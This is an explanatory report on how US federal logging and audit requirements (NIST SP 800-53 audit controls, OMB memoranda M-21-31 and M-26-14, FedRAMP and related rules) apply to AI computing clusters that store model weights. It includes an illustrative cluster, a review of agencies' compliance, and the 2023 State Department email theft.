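# US federal logging and audit requirements applied to AI computing clusters

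## What logging rules are and which AI clusters they bind

US federal logging rules specify which events a government computer system must record, how long the agency keeps those records and who reviews them. They apply to federal computers of every kind, including artificial intelligence (AI) clusters. An AI cluster consists of hundreds or thousands of servers full of graphics processors (GPUs), connected by fast networks so that they can train or run AI models as if they were one machine. The rules apply to a cluster when a federal agency owns it or a company operates it on an agency's behalf. They mostly do not apply to the clusters that private AI laboratories use to train their own models, although contracts can impose some of the same requirements.

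### Audit records and their two uses

The basic unit of logging is the audit record, an entry that a system writes about one event. It records what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity involved. The federal requirements for contractors, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* reproduces, define an event as any observable occurrence in a system and let each organization choose the types that matter for its security, such as password changes and failed logons. On an AI cluster, a record might show that a particular engineer's account successfully read a file of model weights from a login server at 02:14. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

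Agencies keep these records for two purposes. The first, as named in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-26-14, is continuous event monitoring. Records usually go to a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches logs and alerts to try to catch intruders during an intrusion. The second is threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics. Investigators who know or suspect that somebody got in search old records to work out how, where the intruder went next and what data the intruder touched.

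Monitoring requires recent records stored in a form that software can query immediately, while reconstructing an intrusion requires old records from many machines, because intruders move between systems and may go unnoticed for a long time. Reconstruction is especially important when model weights are stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and disrupts nothing, so the records may be the only trace.

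### The chain of authority

Federal logging rules trace back to *Federal agency responsibilities*, a section of the U.S. Code that is central to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems in proportion to the harm that unauthorized access or destruction could do. This duty extends to systems that a contractor or other organization uses or operates on the agency's behalf. The section does not mention logs, and its closest provisions concern incidents. An agency must have procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to incidents, notify Congress of a major one within seven days, and describe the year's major incidents in an annual report, including the threat actors and the impact. An agency would probably need audit records to write that report.

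The statute governs logging indirectly, by requiring agency heads to follow information security standards under a separate provision of title 40, directives from the Secretary of Homeland Security, and policies from the director of OMB. Those documents contain the details.

The standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and first require the agency to rate the system. Under NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), the agency estimates, for each type of information on the system, the harm from a loss of confidentiality (unauthorized people see it), of integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and of availability (people who need it cannot get it). Low impact means a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss. Moderate means a serious effect, where the agency can still perform its primary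 functions, but much less effectively, and individuals may suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury. High means a severe or catastrophic effect, where the agency can no longer perform at least one primary function, or people may die.

NIST's worked example is a purchasing system that holds two types of information. Sensitive contract data rate moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. Routine administrative data rate low on all three. The system takes the highest rating for each objective, so it rates moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. The three ratings are then reduced to one. Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a single high rating makes the whole system high-impact, on the reasoning that a breach of one objective usually damages the others too.

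Under that rule, if an agency decides that theft of one model's weights would do severe harm, every server in the system becomes part of a high-impact system, including servers that never touch that model, unless the agency draws the system boundary so that the model is in a separate system. It is less clear whether an agency would assign that rating. FIPS 199 bases the rating on harm to the agency's operations, its assets and individuals. An agency whose weights are copied still has its model, and the damage depends on what the thief does with the copy. The 2020 baselines document adds harm to other organizations and the nation, which allows a high rating but does not require one.

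A system's impact rating determines its baseline security requirements. NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalog of security requirements, or controls, and its audit and accountability (AU) family covers logging. SP 800-53B selects controls from the catalog for three baselines, one each for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Agencies may tailor a baseline by dropping, adding or adjusting controls if they document a risk-based reason. They may not remove a control that pertains to a requirement of federal law or policy, so an agency cannot use tailoring to avoid complying with an OMB logging memorandum.

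The baselines also rest on assumptions that poorly suit systems that store valuable model weights. NIST lists several conditions the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-resourced intruders who stay in a network for a long time). These are arguably the two threats that the owner of an expensive model has most reason to fear. An agency that faces either one needs further controls from the catalog.

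NIST cannot itself compel anyone to follow its guidelines, which it describes as nonregulatory, but FISMA and OMB's Circular A-130, the general policy on managing federal information, together require a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200) links impact ratings to the SP 800-53 controls and notes that FISMA has no provision for waivers from the mandatory standards. Agencies then write these requirements into their own rules. For example, the Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) derive the department's logging rules from FISMA, Circular A-130, FIPS 200 and SP 800-53, and cover outsourced and cloud services as well as the department's own machines.

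OMB memorandum M-26-14, dated May 22, 2026, sets minimum log retention periods and a scale for scoring each system's logging, details that the catalog leaves open. It rescinded M-21-31, the 2021 memorandum. In August 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defense, published the Logging Reference Architecture (LRA), a guide to implementing M-26-14.

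The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses commercial cloud services for agency use, with its own requirements drawn from the same catalog. It published new consolidated rules in June 2026. According to *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, FedRAMP now certifies a service while each agency authorizes its own use of it, and FedRAMP's baselines are no longer called Low, Moderate and High.

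### An AI cluster in four zones

*High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli et al., 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones. The scheme also fits AI clusters fairly well, since the servers it describes often use GPUs to train models.

Users enter the cluster through the access zone, the only one of the four zones that connects directly to outside networks. It has login nodes (a node is one server in the cluster), from which users start jobs, and often data transfer nodes, which move files in and out.

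Administrators work in the management zone. The scheduler runs there, which is software such as Slurm or Kubernetes that assigns jobs to nodes and records who submitted them. The zone also stores the entire system's logs and contains the servers that process them and alert administrators to problems. Relevant records also go to the security team's analysis software, which may be outside the cluster. Ordinary users cannot access this zone directly, and administrators must pass extra checks to enter it. From the zone, administrators can control each server's management controller, a small computer that works independently of the server's main processor and operating system. They can use the controller to turn a server back on or install a new operating system.

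The computing zone holds the nodes that run calculations, from a handful to tens of thousands, with high-speed links between them. The data storage zone holds one or more parallel file systems, which spread files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. It also holds slower long-term storage. Capacity reaches petabytes and sometimes exabytes.

Guo and colleagues describe how data move in enough detail to follow a model through a training run, though they do not discuss model weights by name. While the job runs, the weights sit in GPU memory in the computing zone. The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and usually of the training state, so that it can resume after a failure. Checkpoints are intermediate results, which belong in the data storage zone. Many clusters first write them to a burst buffer, a layer of fast storage often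 inside the compute node, because large numbers of nodes writing at once would overload the parallel file system. A copy of the weights may therefore be stored on the nodes' own drives for a time.

After training, the finished weights may move to campaign storage, which keeps files for years, or to an archive, which keeps them for decades. The parallel file system is mainly for temporary storage, and some sites delete its older files automatically. A model leaving the cluster normally passes through a data transfer node in the access zone. Guo and colleagues warn that a finished job can leave data in a node's memory and GPUs, and they recommend clearing both before the next user's job starts.

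Weights are thus stored in three zones. The management zone doesn't need to hold any, but its administrators can reach the other three, and the isolation between machines can be weak. Guo and colleagues note that, depending on configuration, full administrator rights on one compute node may be equivalent to full rights on every system in the cluster.

The later sections test the rules on one example cluster. It is illustrative and describes no real installation.

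| Component | Number | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers, with eight GPUs each | 1,000 | Computing |
| Management controllers, one per GPU server | 1,000 | Computing, on the management network |
| Data processing units, one per GPU server | 1,000 | Computing |
| Network switches | 150 | Management |
| Storage servers | 40 | Data storage |
| Login and management nodes | 10 | Access and management |
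| Total | 3,200 | |

A data processing unit is a network card with its own processors and operating system that handles network and storage traffic for its server. The switches appear under management because, as Guo and colleagues describe, administrators often run them from there.

The cluster has 8,000 GPUs, but the relevant count for logging is the 3,200 devices that could produce a log. Only 1,050 of these are servers in the ordinary sense. An agency that treats each management controller and data processing unit as part of its host would count 1,200 devices instead. The choice affects the agency's score, because M-26-14 measures the share of a system's hardware and software assets whose logs the agency can search and retrieve. By contrast, NIST notes in SP 800-53B that auditing controls typically apply to the components that provide auditing, and not necessarily to every user-level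 component.

### Whom the rules bind

If a civilian agency owns the example cluster, FISMA, the NIST standards and M-26-14 all apply. They still apply if the agency hires a company to run it, because M-26-14 covers every information system that an agency owns or operates, or that third parties own or operate on its behalf. This arrangement is common in federal supercomputing. For example, the Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a contractor manages it.

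M-26-14 exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for classified information, intelligence activities and the command of military forces. A cluster that trains models on classified intelligence would therefore be exempt. The memo also exempts other Defense Department and intelligence community systems, but only those whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the mission. The head of an agency with a national security system is still responsible for protecting it in proportion to the risk, under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *National security systems*. The Committee on National Security Systems has its own instruction for rating these systems and selecting their controls.

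Neither FISMA nor M-26-14 applies to a cluster that a private laboratory owns and uses to train its own models on its own data, because the laboratory is not an agency and does not act for one. Under that framework, federal logging requirements apply to the cluster only if a contract includes them or the laboratory chooses to adopt them.

FedRAMP is one way a contract can bring an AI cluster under federal logging requirements. A laboratory that sells agencies access to a model as a cloud service has to meet FedRAMP's requirements for that service. The requirements cover the servers that answer the agencies' queries, because those servers handle federal data, but need not cover the training cluster if the laboratory keeps it separate from them. The same model weights can then be on both systems, and a thief could take them from the training cluster, where only company policy governs logging.

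Logging rules can also bind a cluster because of the sensitive data it holds. SP 800-171 sets requirements for nonfederal systems that hold controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. NIST intends agencies to write these requirements into contracts, and they cover the components that process, store or transmit the information as well as those that protect such components. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks defense contractors' compliance. If a laboratory tuned a model for the Defense Department on controlled data, the requirements would cover the GPU nodes and file system that held the data, as well as the servers that protect them.

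Under the logging requirement, as reproduced by STIG Viewer, contractors must create and keep audit logs to the extent needed to monitor, analyze, investigate and report unlawful or unauthorized activity. The requirement doesn't specify how many months to keep the logs, and the contractor identifies which types of events to log. A contractor could comply with far fewer records than a civilian agency must keep under M-26-14.

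A laboratory may also adopt the federal rules voluntarily. SP 800-53B and SP 800-223 both allow nongovernmental organizations to do so. CISA wrote the LRA for federal civilian agencies but encourages critical infrastructure operators and other government organizations to use it as a benchmark, according to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Help Net Security). An AI laboratory could use it the same way. It could also choose its monitoring based on the attackers it expects, using the security levels, SL1 to SL5, that the research organization RAND proposed for protecting model weights.

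In January 2025 the government tried a third route, export law, with the AI diffusion rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that companies could apply to become validated end users, which would not need a separate license for each purchase and whose chips would not count against the host country's allocation. The conditions included compliance with FedRAMP High, then the program's strictest tier, for the security of chips and data. A law firm's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, describes the condition as standards equivalent to FedRAMP's.

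The rule would have applied FedRAMP High, including its logging controls, to data centers abroad, but only to those whose operators sought the status. The applicant was the owner of the chips. If other firms ran the building or its physical security, BIS could ask the applicant for written assurances from them. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the rule as defunct, and foreign data centers have no obligations under it.

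## The audit controls in NIST SP 800-53

The AU family in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) runs from AU-1 to AU-16, though NIST has withdrawn AU-15. Many controls have enhancements, which are extra requirements numbered in parentheses, so AU-9(2) is the second enhancement of AU-9. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a web page that reproduces the current text, lists 56 controls and enhancements. The low baseline includes 10 of them, the moderate baseline 16 and the high baseline 25. No security baseline includes the other 31, but an agency may adopt any of them by tailoring.

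| Control | Low | Moderate adds | High adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-1 Policy and procedures | Yes | | |
| AU-2 Event logging | Yes | | |
| AU-3 Content of audit records | Yes | (1) Additional information | |
| AU-4 Log storage capacity | Yes | | |
| AU-5 Response to logging failures | Yes | | (1) Capacity warning; (2) Real-time alerts |
| AU-6 Review, analysis and reporting | Yes | (1) Automated integration; (3) Correlation across repositories | (5) Integrated analysis; (6) Correlation with physical monitoring |
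| AU-7 Record reduction and reports | No | AU-7; (1) Automatic processing | |
| AU-8 Time stamps | Yes | | |
| AU-9 Protection of audit information | Yes | (4) Access by few privileged users | (2) Separate storage; (3) Cryptographic protection |
| AU-10 Non-repudiation | No | | AU-10 |
| AU-11 Retention | Yes | | |
| AU-12 Record generation | Yes | | (1) System-wide, time-correlated trail; (3) Changes by authorized individuals |
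| AU-13, AU-14, AU-16 | No | | |

These baselines date from 2020 and are still current. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page last updated in July 2026, lists Release 5.2.0 of August 2025 as the newest version of the catalog. That release left the baselines unchanged and, within the AU family, changed only the lists of related controls. It also added a logging requirement outside the AU family, SA-15(13), which concerns the format in which software records events, as Edwards (2025) reports in *NIST Issues Updated Security & Privacy Control Catalog*. No baseline includes that enhancement.

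### Choosing events and writing records

The first audit control, AU-1, requires an audit policy, procedures for carrying it out and an official who manages both. NIST says an agency cannot meet this requirement by restating the controls.

AU-2 requires the agency to list the event types that its system can log, consult the other offices that need the records, and select the types that the system will log. The agency must also write down why the selection is adequate for investigating an incident afterwards, and review the selection periodically. NIST suggests event types such as password changes, failed logons, changes to security attributes, and the use of administrator privileges.

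NIST also notes that a system may need the capability to log every file access, successful or not, but that an agency may turn it on only in specific circumstances because it can slow the system. This is reasonable for many systems but risky for a cluster that stores model weights. Stealing the weights requires reading them, often through an account that has permission to do so. Records of failed accesses would then show nothing unusual, and without logs of successful reads, investigators would have to rely on indirect evidence such as login records and network traffic.

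AU-3 requires each audit record to contain six elements, from the type of event to the identities involved. In practice these are fields such as a time stamp, source and destination addresses, a user or process identifier, a success or failure code and any filenames. The moderate baseline adds AU-3(1), under which the agency specifies further fields, such as the individual identity behind a group account, which is one of NIST's examples. If several administrators of a cluster share one account, a record without that field shows only that someone with access to the account took an action. NIST also warns that unneeded fields can mislead analysts, make relevant information harder to find and expose personal details.

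AU-12 requires the system to produce the records. The agency names the components that must be able to generate them and the staff who may choose which events each component logs. If the agency in the previous section's example named only its 1,050 ordinary servers, AU-12 would not require the 1,000 management controllers to log anything, even though an intruder could use one to reinstall a server's operating system.

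The high baseline adds AU-12(3), which requires that authorized staff be able to change, within a set time, what a component logs. NIST explains that an agency that limits logging to save resources can extend it when a threat appears. A SOC that suspected an intruder could therefore switch on file-access logging for the storage servers, but the new records would not include any copying that had already finished.

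AU-8 requires systems to time-stamp audit records from their internal clocks, using Coordinated Universal Time or a known offset from it, with a precision that the agency chooses. NIST defines that precision as how closely a machine's clock agrees with a reference clock, for example to within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Agreement between machines is critical when investigators follow an intruder through a cluster. If a script logs in to a management node and, half a second later, opens a session on a storage server whose clock is two seconds behind, the storage server's record will appear to come first, and the investigators may look for the wrong entry point.

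AU-12(1), which is only in the high baseline, addresses this problem. The agency must compile records from the components it names into one system-wide audit trail, with time stamps that agree to within a tolerance it sets. The trail can be logical, meaning that the records may stay in different places as long as the agency can reliably put them in order. SC-45, the separate control on synchronizing clocks, is in none of NIST's three baselines, so the agency can choose how to meet the tolerance.

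### Storing and protecting records

AU-4 requires enough storage to hold the logs for as long as the agency has decided to keep them. AU-5 covers logging failures, such as a software error or a full disk. The system must alert designated staff within a set time and then take any further action the agency has specified. NIST's examples are overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and no longer generating records. Agencies may also choose to do nothing beyond the alert.

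Shutting down an AI cluster when audit logging fails prevents unrecorded activity but interrupts every training job. If the system instead overwrites its oldest records, an intruder could erase the records of a break-in by triggering large numbers of harmless events. The high baseline reduces this risk by adding a warning when storage reaches a set share of its capacity, AU-5(1), and alerts within seconds for the failures that the agency considers most serious, AU-5(2). Automatic shutdown is a separate enhancement, AU-5(4), and no baseline includes it.

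At every impact level, AU-9 requires the agency to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion, and to alert staff when it detects any of these. An administrator with full rights to a machine can usually edit its logs or switch logging off, so the moderate baseline adds AU-9(4), which lets only a subset of privileged users manage logging. On a cluster, the engineers who run the scheduler would then have no rights over the log server.

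The high baseline adds AU-9(2), which requires the system to store its audit records on a physically different system or component from the one that produced them. If an intruder takes over a GPU node and deletes its local log, the copies already sent elsewhere survive. The agency decides how often the node sends its records. With hourly transfers, an intruder who gained administrator rights could erase up to an hour of evidence, including the record of the break-in.

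AU-9(2) has a second weakness that is particular to clusters. It allows audit records to be stored on another component of the same system, so a log server inside the cluster would qualify. But if administrator rights on one node extend to every other system in the cluster, an intruder with those rights could also reach the log server. Storing the records outside the cluster, under different accounts, would protect them much better.

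AU-9(3), also in the high baseline, requires cryptography to protect the integrity of logs and logging tools. NIST's example is a signed hash. Software computes a hash of a record, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the record changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the record still matches its fingerprint. A signed hash exposes tampering but cannot restore a lost record, and an intruder who obtains the secret key can sign false records. The protection is therefore weaker when the machine that writes the log also holds the key.

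The catalog has several stronger measures that no baseline requires. For example, AU-9(1) requires writing logs to hardware-enforced, write-once media, AU-9(5) requires two people to approve moving or deleting logs, and AU-9(7) requires storing logs on a machine with a different operating system from the one being audited. An agency worried about an insider with administrator rights would probably want at least AU-9(5).

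### Reviewing and keeping records

AU-6 requires the agency to review its audit records at a frequency it chooses, look for activity it has defined as inappropriate or unusual, and report the findings. The agency must also adjust the level of review when credible information, such as an intelligence report, indicates that the risk has changed. At the moderate baseline, AU-6(1) requires the agency to use automated mechanisms to integrate review, analysis and reporting, and AU-6(3) requires it to correlate records across different repositories.

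The high baseline adds two kinds of comparison. Under AU-6(5), the agency combines its analysis of audit records with at least one other source, such as vulnerability scans, performance data or system monitoring. NIST notes that performance data can reveal attacks that use resources without authorization. On an AI cluster, one sign would be GPUs running at full load while the scheduler shows no job. Under AU-6(6), the agency compares audit records with records of physical access. For example, the agency has reason to investigate if an engineer's account logs in from a console inside the data center on a day when the engineer's badge was not used to enter.

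AU-7, which begins at the moderate baseline, requires a tool that can summarize records and produce reports on demand without changing the original records or their time order. Its enhancement AU-7(1) requires the ability to sort and search records by fields that the agency selects. Low-impact systems must keep and review their logs but need neither capability.

AU-11 requires an agency to keep audit records for a period it sets in line with its records policy, to support investigations and meet legal requirements. The control doesn't specify a number of days or years. NIST lists freedom of information requests, subpoenas and law enforcement as reasons to keep records, and refers agencies to the National Archives' general records schedules. AU-11(1), which covers the ability to read records after years in storage, is not in any baseline.

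AU-10, in the high baseline, requires irrefutable evidence that a particular person, or a process acting for that person, took certain actions. Ordinary records may not provide such evidence. The agency chooses the actions and usually obtains the evidence through digital signatures. On a cluster, the control could cover approval to export a set of model weights, so that the approver could not later deny giving it.

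AU-14 (session audit) requires the ability to record the content of a user's session, including keystrokes and file transfers. It is in no baseline, and NIST recommends activating it only in well-defined situations, such as suspicion of a specific person, because it can slow systems and raises privacy and legal issues. AU-13, also optional, requires agencies to monitor public sites for leaked information. NIST's examples include code-sharing platforms, where stolen model weights would be likely to appear if the thief published them.

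### The blanks that agencies fill

Many of these controls contain organization-defined parameters, which are blanks that each agency fills in, such as the review frequency, the retention period and the list of events to log. Under NIST's tailoring rules, an agency may base its values on its mission, or a law, directive or policy may prescribe them. Once set, the values become a permanent part of the control, and the agency documents them in its security plan. NIST also encourages organizations that often work together to agree on common values.

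The rules can therefore produce very different logs. The table shows two invented ways of filling in the blanks for a login to a management node in the example cluster. In the first, a federal agency owns the cluster and has rated it high-impact. In the second, a private laboratory, which M-26-14 does not bind, owns the cluster and has voluntarily adopted the low baseline.

| Blank | Federal agency, high baseline | Private laboratory, low baseline |
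|---|---|---|
| AU-2: events the system can log | Successful and failed logins, logouts, use of administrator rights, file reads and writes | The same |
| AU-2: events the system does log | Every successful or failed login, every logout and every use of administrator rights | Failed logins only |
| AU-2: review of the list | Every year and after each incident | Every three years |
| AU-3(1): additional fields | Authentication method, session number, person behind any shared account | None, since the low baseline omits AU-3(1) |
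| AU-11: retention period | Three years, or the M-26-14 minimum if that is longer | 30 days |

AU-3 itself has no blank to fill in, so both systems include the same six elements in every record. At the agency, a login record would show that a remote login occurred at 02:14:07 UTC on the third management node, came from a login node's address, succeeded, and used a named engineer's account. The additional fields would show that the engineer used a hardware key and give a session number that links the login to later commands.

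Now suppose an intruder has stolen the engineer's credentials and logs in on the first attempt. The agency has a complete record of the login, including a source address that may look out of place. The laboratory has no record, because no login failed. If the intruder mistyped the password once, the laboratory would have a record of that failed login, but would delete it after 30 days.

The laboratory's choices might not pass an assessment. AU-2 requires a written rationale for why the chosen events are adequate for investigations, and a strict assessor could reject the rationale for a list that omits successful logins. However, the catalog defines no minimum list for the assessor to apply. When FedRAMP certifies cloud services, it sets values for a few of the blanks in the audit family, but not for the AU-2 event list or the AU-11 retention period.

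AU-2 refers readers to SP 800-92, NIST's guide to log management, for general advice on logging. NIST released a draft revision of the guide in October 2023, and NIST's *Log Management* page (2021), last updated in November 2025, still lists that draft as the latest version.

Some agencies require controls that no NIST baseline includes. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) adds several, including central review of records from many components (AU-6(4)), two-person approval (AU-9(5)), and coordination of audit information between organizations (AU-16). AU-16 is relevant to contractor-run clusters because, according to NIST, it is often hard to preserve the identity of the person who made a request when the request passes between organizations' systems.

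### Controls outside the family

Controls in other families limit the freedom that AU-2 allows. NIST names 19 controls and enhancements that may require logging of particular events, and AC-6(9), in the access control family, is probably the most important of them for a cluster. It applies from the moderate baseline upward and requires the agency to log the execution of privileged functions, with no blank for the agency to fill in. NIST's reason is that authorized users, or intruders who have taken over their accounts, may misuse those functions, and logging is one way to detect this. On a cluster, privileged functions would include changing the scheduler's configuration, creating an administrator account and reinstalling a compute node.

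Another example is AC-17(1), which is also in the moderate and high baselines and requires automated monitoring and control of remote access. NIST explains that this involves auditing remote users' connections to servers and other components, and that AU-2 governs the logging. If the laboratory in the example had chosen the moderate baseline, it would have found it much harder to justify logging only failed logins.

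SI-4 covers system monitoring, which uses audit records. It requires agencies to monitor every system, at every impact level, for attacks, signs of possible attacks and unauthorized connections. It differs from AU-6 mainly in timing. An agency can meet AU-6 by reviewing records once a week, but the SI-4 enhancements in the moderate baseline require automated tools that support near real-time analysis, monitoring of inbound and outbound traffic, and alerts when the system shows signs of compromise. The high baseline adds closer monitoring of privileged users and the ability to inspect some encrypted traffic.

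These additions could reveal the theft of a large model, since its weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and would have to leave through the cluster's outside connections. But a thief could split the file into small pieces and send them over several weeks. The enhancement SI-4(18) addresses this method by requiring analysis of outbound traffic for covert exfiltration. NIST does not include it in any baseline, nor does it include SC-7(10), which concerns preventing exfiltration at the system's boundary.

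CA-7, on continuous monitoring, requires the agency to monitor the security controls themselves, whereas SI-4 covers monitoring the system for intruders. The agency chooses measures, decides how often to check them, assesses the controls on that schedule and reports the results to the officials responsible for the system. If 50 of the example cluster's GPU nodes stopped sending logs after a software update, a CA-7 program that tracked the number of reporting nodes would show the drop. CA-7 applies at all three levels, and independent assessors must take part at the moderate and high levels.

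### What an assessment tests

The main criticism of this system is that assessors check whether each control exists, so a system can pass every check even though nobody would notice an intruder. NIST partly agrees, writing in SP 800-53B that assessments have traditionally passed or failed each control separately, although protection seldom comes from a single control. It concludes, leniently, that one failed control may not matter if the others still provide the protection an agency needs. By the same reasoning, a cluster could pass on AU-2, AU-6, AU-9 and AU-12 separately and still have no record of somebody copying a checkpoint, because the agency left successful file reads off its event list.

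NIST suggests grouping controls that serve a common purpose into "capabilities" and judging whether each group works as a whole. For an AI cluster, one capability might be detecting the copying of model weights. It would combine file-access records from storage, login records, outbound traffic monitoring and a security operations center that reviews all of them. NIST offers this approach for organizations to consider, so an agency can still assess its controls one at a time.

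The procedures in SP 800-53A, the companion guide for assessors, address the criticism more directly. NIST (2025) updated them together with the catalog in Release 5.2.0. Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test mechanisms. An assessor who uses all three methods can do much more than confirm that a logging policy exists. In the example cluster, the assessor could log in to a management node, find the resulting record on the log server, and ask the analyst on duty how they would learn of an unusual login.

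This reply is only partly convincing, because the assessor tests each control with the values the agency has chosen. If the agency decided to log logins but not file reads, the test confirms that the system logs logins. The procedures can show that logging works as designed, but they are much less suited to showing whether the design would catch a particular attacker. Help Net Security reports that CISA built its August 2026 guidance around the more practical question of whether an agency can use its logs when it is attacked.

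The catalog contains more realistic tests, but most are optional. CA-8 requires penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but it is only in the high baseline. CA-8(2) adds red team exercises, which simulate a real adversary's campaign, and SI-4(9) requires tests of the monitoring tools, but neither is in any baseline. An agency could apply both to the example cluster by having testers copy a dummy checkpoint out through a data transfer node without warning the SOC, then measuring how long the SOC took to notice.

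## The federal logging memoranda of 2021 and 2026

OMB has twice set some of the logging details that SP 800-53 leaves to each agency. Its memorandum M-21-31 of August 2021 listed the types of log that agencies had to collect and set a retention period for each. M-26-14 rescinded it in May 2026. Agencies must now keep logs that support eleven activities, and keep them for a shorter time. Each agency determines which logs it needs for those activities.

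### The rescinded 2021 memorandum

M-21-31 was a response to the SolarWinds intrusion. Many agencies ran SolarWinds' network management software. A foreign group began breaking into the company's network in September 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The group hid malicious code in a software update that customers started installing in spring 2020. The operation became public that December, so an agency that wanted to trace the intruders' first steps on its network needed records about nine months old. Of the 23 large civilian agencies that GAO examined, 18 wrote after-action reports, and 14 of those reports identified changes to make in areas such as event logging, auditing and software patching.

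In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 directed the federal government to improve its logging. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), known as M-21-31, turned that directive into requirements. It gave each type of log a criticality level from 0 to 3, with 0 for the logs most useful in detecting attacks. It rated agencies on four event logging (EL) tiers, according to which criticality levels they had covered. The table's last column gives GAO's count of the 23 agencies when the final deadline passed.

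| Tier | Rating | Logs the agency covered | Deadline | Agencies, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Not effective | Not all of criticality 0 | None | 17 |
| EL1 | Basic | Criticality 0 | August 27, 2022 | 3 |
| EL2 | Intermediate | Criticality 0 to 2 | February 27, 2023 | 0 |
| EL3 | Advanced | All levels | August 27, 2023 | 3 |

The tiers also covered how agencies handled their logs. EL1 required an agency to send logs to central systems in near real time, encrypt them in transit, check them against stored hashes and alert staff if logging stopped unexpectedly. At EL2, the agency's top-level SOC had to have access to all logs of criticality 0 and 1. EL3 added software to detect unusual behavior, such as signs that someone had taken over an administrator's account.

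The catalog of log types filled more than 30 pages. Criticality 0 included records of logins and account changes, and logs from network devices, the main operating systems and the large commercial clouds. Firewalls, databases and virtual machines were mostly at criticality 1, most application logs were at 2, and mainframes were at 3. The catalog listed individual Linux log files, including the one for the mail service, and had a separate row for changes to a spam filter's dictionary.

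The catalog did not name job schedulers such as Slurm, parallel file systems or GPUs. Its closest entries for Linux were changes to scheduled tasks and the log of cron, a tool that runs commands at set times on a single machine. Neither would show who submitted a training job or which nodes it ran on. An agency could have treated Slurm as an ordinary application, which the catalog put at criticality 2. Kubernetes was better covered because it manages containers (packaged programs that run in isolation from one another), and the catalog listed container management at criticality 2 and events in container clusters at criticality 3.

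Storage had firmer coverage, though only by implication. At criticality 0, the Linux entry listed "file and object access" and access through the Network File System, an older protocol for sharing files between machines, "or equivalent". A careful agency would have read this wording as including a parallel file system, but another could have decided that it did not.

Agencies had to keep almost every type of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff could use it easily, and then for 18 months in cheaper cold storage. The exceptions were logs from Google's cloud, which had six months of active storage, and full packet capture (a complete copy of network traffic), which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours.

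### How agencies fared

Twenty of the 23 agencies missed the EL3 deadline, and 17 of those had not reached EL1, which was due a year earlier. The 17, all at EL0, included the Department of Energy, which owns many of the government's largest supercomputers, and the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, which include NIST and CISA respectively. The three at EL1 were the U.S. Agency for International Development, the Social Security Administration and the General Services Administration.

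The three agencies that reached EL3 were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work they had begun before the memorandum. Agriculture, for example, was already consolidating its security operations centers under a 2018 OMB policy. The National Science Foundation credited better licensing and close coordination with the supplier of its log analysis software. None of these explanations suggests that an agency starting from scattered systems could have met the requirements in two years.

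The other agencies told GAO why they had fallen short. Seventeen cited funding or resource constraints, 17 said they needed more storage, 12 described gaps in technology or complications with old systems, and 8 lacked staff. Officials said two years was too short to secure money for people, software licenses and tools. One agency estimated it would need more than nine years unless it received additional funding for contractors. Another collected just over 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70 to comply.

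The scoring also made the results look worse than they were. A tier applied to an agency and all its components, so one system that fell short kept the whole agency at EL0. An official told GAO that his agency was rated EL0 despite having met 98% of the EL1 requirements. The count of 17 therefore combines agencies that had nearly finished with others that may have barely begun, and it does not measure how much logging the government had.

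GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully carry out the logging requirements. As of May 2026, according to GAO, none had provided enough evidence to close its recommendation. OMB rescinded M-21-31 that month, and GAO plans to check the same agencies against M-26-14 instead.

### The 2023 theft of State Department email

In June 2023, analysts at the State Department's security operations center received an alert about unusual access to the department's email, which Microsoft hosts in its cloud. They had written the alert using a log that records each time a person or program opens a message. They reported it to Microsoft, which traced the activity to a hacking group linked to China. The group had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof of login and enter the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

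Microsoft charged extra for the log that exposed the theft, so agencies on its standard tier did not have it, and most of the victims could not have written the same alert. Later in 2023, Microsoft announced that it would expand cloud logging for public bodies regardless of their license, as CISA has noted.

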